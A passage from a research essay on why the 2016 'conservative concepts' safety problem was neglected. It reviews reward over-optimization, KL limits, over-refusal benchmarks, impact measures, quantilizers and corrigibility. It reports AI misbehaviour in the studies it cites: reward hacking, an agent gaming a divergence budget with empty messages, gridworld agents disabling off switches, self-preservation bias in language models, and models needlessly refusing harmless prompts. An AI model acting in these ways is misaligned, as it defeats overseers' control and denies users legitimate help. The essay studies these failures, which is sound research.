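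This advantage depends on the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on two simulated walking and running tasks, using records that mixed expert behaviour with random actions. The algorithm's performance fell as the share of random actions rose. Any system that stays close to its examples needs good ones, including a conservative burrito-maker.

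Conservative Q-learning is weaker evidence on whether conservatism protects enough. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated value of the whole policy is no higher than its true value. This version of their method doesn't guarantee the same for every action, so a search for the highest-valued action could still pick one that is badly overrated. They also describe a stricter version that does guarantee this for each action, but it underestimates values more.

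### Pushing a learned reward too far

The closest practical counterpart to the sufficiency doubt is in training language models on human feedback. The reward model predicts people's ratings imperfectly, so the language model can learn to give answers that score well but that people would dislike.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

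They measured how far a language model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new policy π and its starting policy b:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{b(x)}$$

One simple way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. The divergence is then about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward follows the formula

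$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the pessimistic agent's). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. In terms of divergence, a model that moves four times as far as the best point has lost everything it gained.

Developers therefore often penalize KL divergence from the starting policy. This penalty is related to Taylor's bits of unnaturalness, but it penalizes rare disasters much less. Taylor's measure uses the largest proportional increase in the probability of any outcome, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of the proportional changes across outcomes. Suppose a system raises the chance of a particular deadly burrito from one in a billion to one in 100 and leaves the relative odds of all others unchanged. Its bits of unnaturalness rise to 23, but its KL divergence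 is only about 0.15 nats (0.22 bits).

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimization in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not relieve it.

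A limit on divergence nevertheless remained the usual approach in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call it a "consensus recipe" and ask how large the limit should be. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with a standard deviation of σ. If M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, K is the allowed divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

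$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The gain therefore stops growing once K exceeds roughly log(pM). With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted pattern by having a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller reward models, and the pattern fitted the results well.

This changes the competitiveness doubt somewhat. Up to a point, moving away from familiar behaviour brings real gains, and a stricter limit gives some of them up. Beyond that point, the system has no evidence to guide it to better answers, so a developer who allows more divergence risks over-optimization for no expected gain. In this model, a limit that matches the evidence doesn't reduce performance. But the model covers average rewards and leaves out rare disasters, which are the subject of the sufficiency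 doubt.

Another form of caution is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, much as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. Aouad and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 to 2025 as showing that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce over-optimization. An ensemble can still fail when all its members make the same mistake.

### Why staying close to a model of people can fail

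A limit on divergence from a starting policy is only as safe as that policy. In language models, the starting policy is usually a network trained to predict human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between a human and a network that imitates humans can make the limit unreliable for advanced systems.

Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A system that matches the imitator, and so takes the action one time in 1,000, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

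A reward-seeking system can make this much worse. A good imitator has to give some probability to the hypothesis that a person will behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do something quite different, such as maximizing the system's reward. The imitator's training data doesn't contradict this. If the hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than ordinary behaviour, an imitator that favours short descriptions gives it roughly a millionth of the probability of the ordinary hypothesis. The system can wait for such an event and then switch to the new behaviour. The switch adds about 20 bits of divergence once, however long the new behaviour continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events remain common.

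Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's starting policy. They limited the agent's total divergence from that policy over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

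The agent learned to send empty messages, and the student then tended to send empty replies too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Starting to send empty messages used most of the divergence budget, but continuing used very little. With a 20-nat budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

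A budget of 10 nats sounds strict because it roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, yet Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The result is bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure they predict. Their theorem also describes an idealized imitator that nobody could run. Still, the experiment supports Yudkowsky's worry that a search will find the gaps in a caution rule.

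Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability from any of them. If three models give an action 50%, 40% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and a system with a finite limit on its divergence from the imitator can't take that action. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. This approach is close to the agenda's proposal to accept only unambiguously positive instances. If the true model of the person is among those considered, staying close to the pessimistic imitator is at least as safe as staying close to the actual person.

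This system may also be uncompetitive. It will sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting, and Cohen and colleagues accepted that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They aimed for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". They also had no practical way to build the imitator. An ensemble might approximate it, but they were reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all relevant possibilities.

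Penalties can also do too little and too much in the same system. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that if the reference policy is overconfident, meaning it allows very little variation around its preferred action, the penalty can slow or prevent learning. The researchers used a reference policy whose average behaviour achieved 60% of the best possible performance, so a system that couldn't move away from it would stay well below that best.

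### Needless refusals

Language models provide a rough measure of how much caution reduces a system's everyday usefulness. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and the models then refuse some harmless ones too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question that contains the alarming word "kill" but is about stopping a computer program.

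*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 21 models with public weights. These are some of its results on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that includes many harmless requests that look unsafe.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
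| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so its caution made it much less useful and protected fairly little. Qwen did well on both measures, which suggests that a well-placed boundary between what to refuse and what to answer can keep a model safe without making it much less useful.

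But comparing models doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that R2D, an existing safety-training method, made models refuse many harmful requests but often also greatly increased needless refusals. The paper's proposed method had a better balance but still caused some needless refusals.

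Researchers regard such refusals as a defect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 580 prompts for finding them, and Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied how harmful text in retrieved documents can lead a model to refuse a harmless question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which a second language model judges the answers to harmless prompts and discourages refusals. This work fits the competitiveness doubt, since people who build cautious systems also work to make them less cautious. But they did so by trying to place the boundary for refusals more accurately, which is a reason for more research on conservative concepts.

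These figures are only a loose guide to how much a conservative concept would reduce a system's usefulness. OR-Bench deliberately uses borderline prompts, so its refusal rates are probably higher than those in ordinary conversations. Al Hasan and Biswas did not test the leading closed models, and they used language models as judges, whose ratings agreed well on needless refusals but much less on harmful answers. Also, a model that refuses a question because of the word "kill" does so because the question superficially resembles bad examples, whereas a conservative concept would reject objects for being too unlike the good ones.

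## Testing the explanations against the agenda's other seven problems

The 2016 agenda provides a rough natural experiment because its eight problems had the same authors, were published together and lost most of the same institute's attention about a year later. A good explanation for the neglect of conservative concepts should therefore also fit what happened to the other seven.

### Impact measures

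Impact measures are the closest comparison, because the agenda grouped them with conservative concepts. In its example, a system that has to build a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed measuring impact by comparing the world if the system acted with the world if it did nothing. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the system could then lower its measured impact by building the house and keeping the family out, because living there would change the family's life.

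The first major follow-up came from DeepMind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, cite the agenda in their first sentence, next to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". At each step, their agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, since breaking it would save only a few steps, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

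Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

R(s; x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it can never get there. Suppose a world has ten states, all easy to reach from the baseline. An action that makes six of them permanently unreachable has a penalty of about 0.6, and one that makes only one unreachable has a penalty of about 0.1. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give both actions the maximum penalty.

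Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. With the cruder measure, every way of moving the box had the same penalty, so the agent pushed it into a corner, where nobody could get it out.

The agent's behaviour also depended on the baseline it compared the world with. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back so that it would break. Relative reachability avoided all the bad behaviours when it compared each action only with doing nothing at that step.

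These results show the penalty at its best setting. For each test, the researchers chose the β that performed best by the designers' true preferences, which designers usually can't measure outside a toy world. The exact method also needs the reachability between every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs in a world with a million states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

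$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it switched to auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two such goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes these values to 7 and 12. The changes of 3 and 2 add up to 5 out of 20, so at the default λ of 0.67 the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17.

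AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as much as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test. AUP passed all five of the paper's gridworld tests, including that one, but it needed a perfect model of the world, and a version without one disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass the off-switch test too if it used their baseline and counted gains.

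Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which is surprising because none of them described what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues favour the explanation that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting the agent's ability to pursue random goals also protects its ability to pursue the right one.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from testing in worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. The agent earns rewards for building or removing patterns of cells, and its side effects are its changes to green cells that its reward ignores. This table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without AUP's penalty.

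| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Avoiding side effects reduced performance on the main task in only one of the four tasks, although SafeLife's creators had speculated that it must do so. At high values of λ, however, the agent was so cautious that it stopped moving entirely.

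Turner's "conservative agency" doesn't give the agent a narrower idea of its goal. An attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent that has to make a screwdriver could still make a tiny one, and might prefer to, since a tiny screwdriver uses less metal. Progress on impact measures therefore did little for conservative concepts.

Other groups also worked on limiting side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein that learns a separate penalty for side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, covers a variant that measures whether an agent could still complete possible future tasks.

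Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and let the weight of the penalty adjust itself:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

In the simplest case, the loss ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 after a safe action. The step size is η, and α is the violation rate people will tolerate. If α is 5%, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Under mild conditions, the long-run violation rate then stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a test on coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. The method has to observe violations to count them, and it limits how often they happen without ruling them out.

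By 2026, researchers were also checking for side effects from agents that operate ordinary software. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a separate check for unrequested actions, such as adding extra items to a shopping cart. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests whether agents that fail at a task leave changes in files or records.

### Mild optimization

Mild optimization had a formal result before the agenda came out. The result limits the expected harm from a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions. Taylor and colleagues preferred the quantilizer to a simple threshold because a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success might start with the plan of making as many as physically possible, which easily meets the threshold.

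Several researchers built on the idea. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied quantilizing agents whose observed rewards may be false. They left open whether an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. They also thanked Taylor for her comments. Ryan Carey, who had helped with the agenda at MIRI, published another definition of quantilization in 2019.

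*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed formula for quantilizers that also handles ties. For example, suppose an agent has ten equally common actions and chooses from the top 25%. If one action is best and three tie for second place, the best action gets a probability of 40% and the other three get 20% each. However, the paper uses the formula to support a warning, by including quantilizers in a study of decision-makers that tend to seek power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains the same definition.

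The main difficulty with quantilizing, how to choose the base distribution, barely changed. MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant returned to it in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compared quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is safer than searching hard and ending up with only bad apples. But they asked where a trusted distribution would come from.

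Language models later provided a partial answer, because a network that predicts human writing can serve as the base distribution. The usual penalty for moving away from that network is in practice a form of mild optimization, though it lacks the quantilizer's guarantee. No source shows that developers got the idea from quantilizers.

Quantilizers led to a few papers in a decade, far fewer than one might expect after such a neat early result.

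### The other five problems

Inductive ambiguity identification also had a formal starting point, "Knows What It Knows" learning. MIRI's own work on it used a weaker assumption. If P is the right prior over possible labelling rules and Q is the system's prior, then

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f)$$

for every rule f. With k = 100, a rule that deserves a probability of 50% gets at least 0.5%, so the system never quite dismisses it. In her talk, Taylor reported initial results suggesting that a system could avoid catastrophic behaviour in some cases under this assumption. She later thought the work was probably a dead end. Meanwhile, out-of-distribution detection became a large field. The second half of the problem, getting a system to ask, remains hard. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask for clarification in new tasks where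 it was unclear which contact the user meant.

The robust human imitation problem was to build a system that learns from a person's past answers and has a statistical guarantee that it will eventually answer new questions well. Language models imitate human writing on an enormous scale, so in one sense this was the agenda's most successful problem. But they lack the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues argued that even a good imitator may not keep a stronger system safe.

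Informed oversight became part of scalable oversight, one of the problems in "Concrete Problems". Taylor and colleagues had distinguished the two. Scalable oversight was originally about hard-to-obtain feedback, while informed oversight was about complex and possibly deceptive systems. Overman and Bayati now use "scalable oversight" for supervising systems that may be more capable than their evaluators, which is much closer to the agenda's problem. They list about a dozen lines of work, including debates between AI systems, methods that break a hard judgment into easier ones, and AI control, which tries to keep a system safe even if it is working against its developers.

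Work on generalizable environmental goals mostly continues as research on reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues thought all reward hacking could be seen as a failure to specify goals about the world. Later researchers have often tried to make false rewards less harmful instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, uses disagreement among several value estimates, and among human raters, as a sign that a reward may be wrong. This method assumes that large errors come with high uncertainty. If every estimate gives a photograph of a sandwich the same value as a real sandwich, there is no disagreement to detect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a reason why specifying the right goal may be so hard. It proves that, under certain conditions, a safe reward function must contain a prohibitive amount of information about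 the true one.

Work on averting instrumental incentives continued as research on corrigibility, power-seeking and self-preservation. The agenda's aim was to let people change a system's goal without giving the system a reason to cause or prevent the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to turn any goal of a certain basic type into one that accepts updates, and proves that, under a further condition, this doesn't reduce performance. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests experimentally how a model decides whether a new system should replace an old one, first in the old system's role and then in the new one's. A biased model exaggerates the drawbacks of switching in the old system's role and dismisses them in the new one's. The bias was strongest when the two systems differed in performance by less than 2%.

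### What each explanation predicts

The next table sorts the eight problems by features they had in 2016. The last column is a rough judgment, and another reader might place one or two problems higher or lower.

| Problem | Matching entry in "Concrete Problems" | Formal starting point in 2016 | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | Distributional shift | Yes | Large, mostly under other names |
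| Human imitation | None | Partial | Large on imitation, small on guarantees |
| Informed oversight | Scalable oversight | Little | Large, under the other paper's name |
| Environmental goals | Reward hacking | Partial | Large on reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | None | Yes, in Taylor's earlier post | One forum post |
| Impact measures | Avoiding side effects | Yes, but flawed | Substantial, partly under its own name |
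| Mild optimization | None | Yes | Small |
| Instrumental incentives | None | Partial | Substantial, under several names |

The five explanations lead to different predictions about this record.

| Explanation | Prediction | Where the record agrees | Where it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI moved on | All eight problems languish | Conservative concepts and, to some extent, mild optimization | Impact measures, oversight and most of the others |
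| Deep-learning researchers preferred experiments | Problems with benchmarks thrive | Ambiguity, reward hacking and impact measures | Instrumental incentives, where much of the work was theoretical |
| Other fields absorbed the problems | They survive under new names | Ambiguity, oversight and environmental goals | Quantilizers kept their name, and little work covers searches for edge cases |
| Precise statement was difficult | Problems with a formal measure thrive | Impact measures | Mild optimization had one and stayed small, while oversight grew without one |
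| Cautious systems seemed uncompetitive or unsafe | All work on cautious agents fades | Conservative concepts and, to some extent, mild optimization | Impact measures |

MIRI's exit is the weakest explanation on its own, because researchers at DeepMind and Oregon State University took up impact measures anyway. They could also still consult Taylor, the agenda's lead, whom Krakovna and colleagues thanked for conversations about their work. MIRI's exit might still have mattered more for the conservative concepts problem, which nobody else promoted.

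The prediction about benchmarks fits better, but research may have led to the benchmarks rather than the reverse. Impact measures had no established benchmark in 2016. Krakovna and colleagues built the sushi and vase tests because they were already working on the problem, and Turner and colleagues added a test with an off switch. Researchers could have built a screwdriver test in the same way. Impact measures did have an advantage, because a broken vase is easy to recognise, while somebody has to decide which screwdrivers are strange.

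The absorption explanation agrees with most of the table, partly because its prediction is so loose. If imitation by language models counts as robust human imitation, almost any problem will have survived under some name. A stricter test is whether the later work kept the part that made the problem difficult. Scalable oversight passes this test, since researchers in that field study deceptive systems. Research on reward hacking passes only partly, and out-of-distribution detection mostly fails, because its evaluations rarely include a strong search.

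Mild optimization is the clearest evidence against the simple explanation that problems were neglected because they were hard to state precisely. It had an exact rule and a proof but still attracted few researchers. Conservative concepts had a closely related bound from the same person. A better explanation might be that, to attract research, a problem needs a definition that researchers can compute in an experiment. AUP needs only auxiliary goals and some way to learn their values, but a quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, which nobody had.

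Doubts about competitiveness are also a weak explanation, since researchers who worked on impact measures treated the performance lost to caution as something to measure and reduce. The doubts might have discouraged work on conservative concepts in particular, but then something other than caution must explain why they didn't also discourage work on impact measures.

Whether a problem had its own entry in "Concrete Problems" matches the amount of later work better than any other feature in the table, but this feature isn't specific to any one of the five explanations. All four problems with their own entry later attracted a lot of work, and the two problems with the least work had no entry. The first AUP paper quotes "Concrete Problems" but doesn't list the 2016 agenda in its references, so its readers could have learned about side effects without hearing of conservative concepts. This supports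 the idea that the more experimental agenda directed people's attention, though both papers may just have included the topics that researchers already found promising.

### The limits of eight cases

Eight problems are too few to settle the matter. If four did well and four did badly, a feature that four problems have by chance would match this division perfectly one time in 70. Someone who tries ten unrelated features would have about a 13% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The match with "Concrete Problems" is imperfect, because work on instrumental incentives also grew. The judgments about which problems did well also come from people who already know the outcome.

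Some of the problems are also related. In her talk, Taylor presented impact measures, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives as three responses to one problem, negative side effects. Her example was a robot that has a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich and could raise it to 99.9999% by stopping people from switching it off. Penalizing impact, designing the robot to stop optimizing at 99.9%, or removing its incentive to resist might each help. Someone who worked on one of these had a reason to learn about the other two, as Turner did. Conservative concepts was the only problem under its heading, so it gained fewer researchers from neighbouring topics, although it was connected to ambiguity identification.

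One possibility is that the neglect of conservative concepts has no special cause. Most items on any research agenda may get little follow-up, and people may ask about this one only because it was among them. There seems to be no good estimate of how often agenda problems are neglected, but even a fairly low rate would make at least one such case likely. If each of the eight problems independently had a 20% chance of attracting almost no work, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

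The strict rule for direct follow-up also makes the conservative concepts problem look more unusual than it is. If the same rule were applied to the agenda's other problems, most research on language models and out-of-distribution detection would not count for them either, and robust human imitation might look nearly as neglected.

This view is probably right that one neglected problem out of eight needs no special cause. It doesn't explain why conservative concepts was neglected instead of impact measures, but that may be partly luck. Krakovna co-wrote both the paper on relative reachability and an early paper on quantilizing agents, and Turner co-wrote both AUP papers and went on to study power-seeking. In an area this small, one doctoral student interested in a different problem could have changed the comparison.
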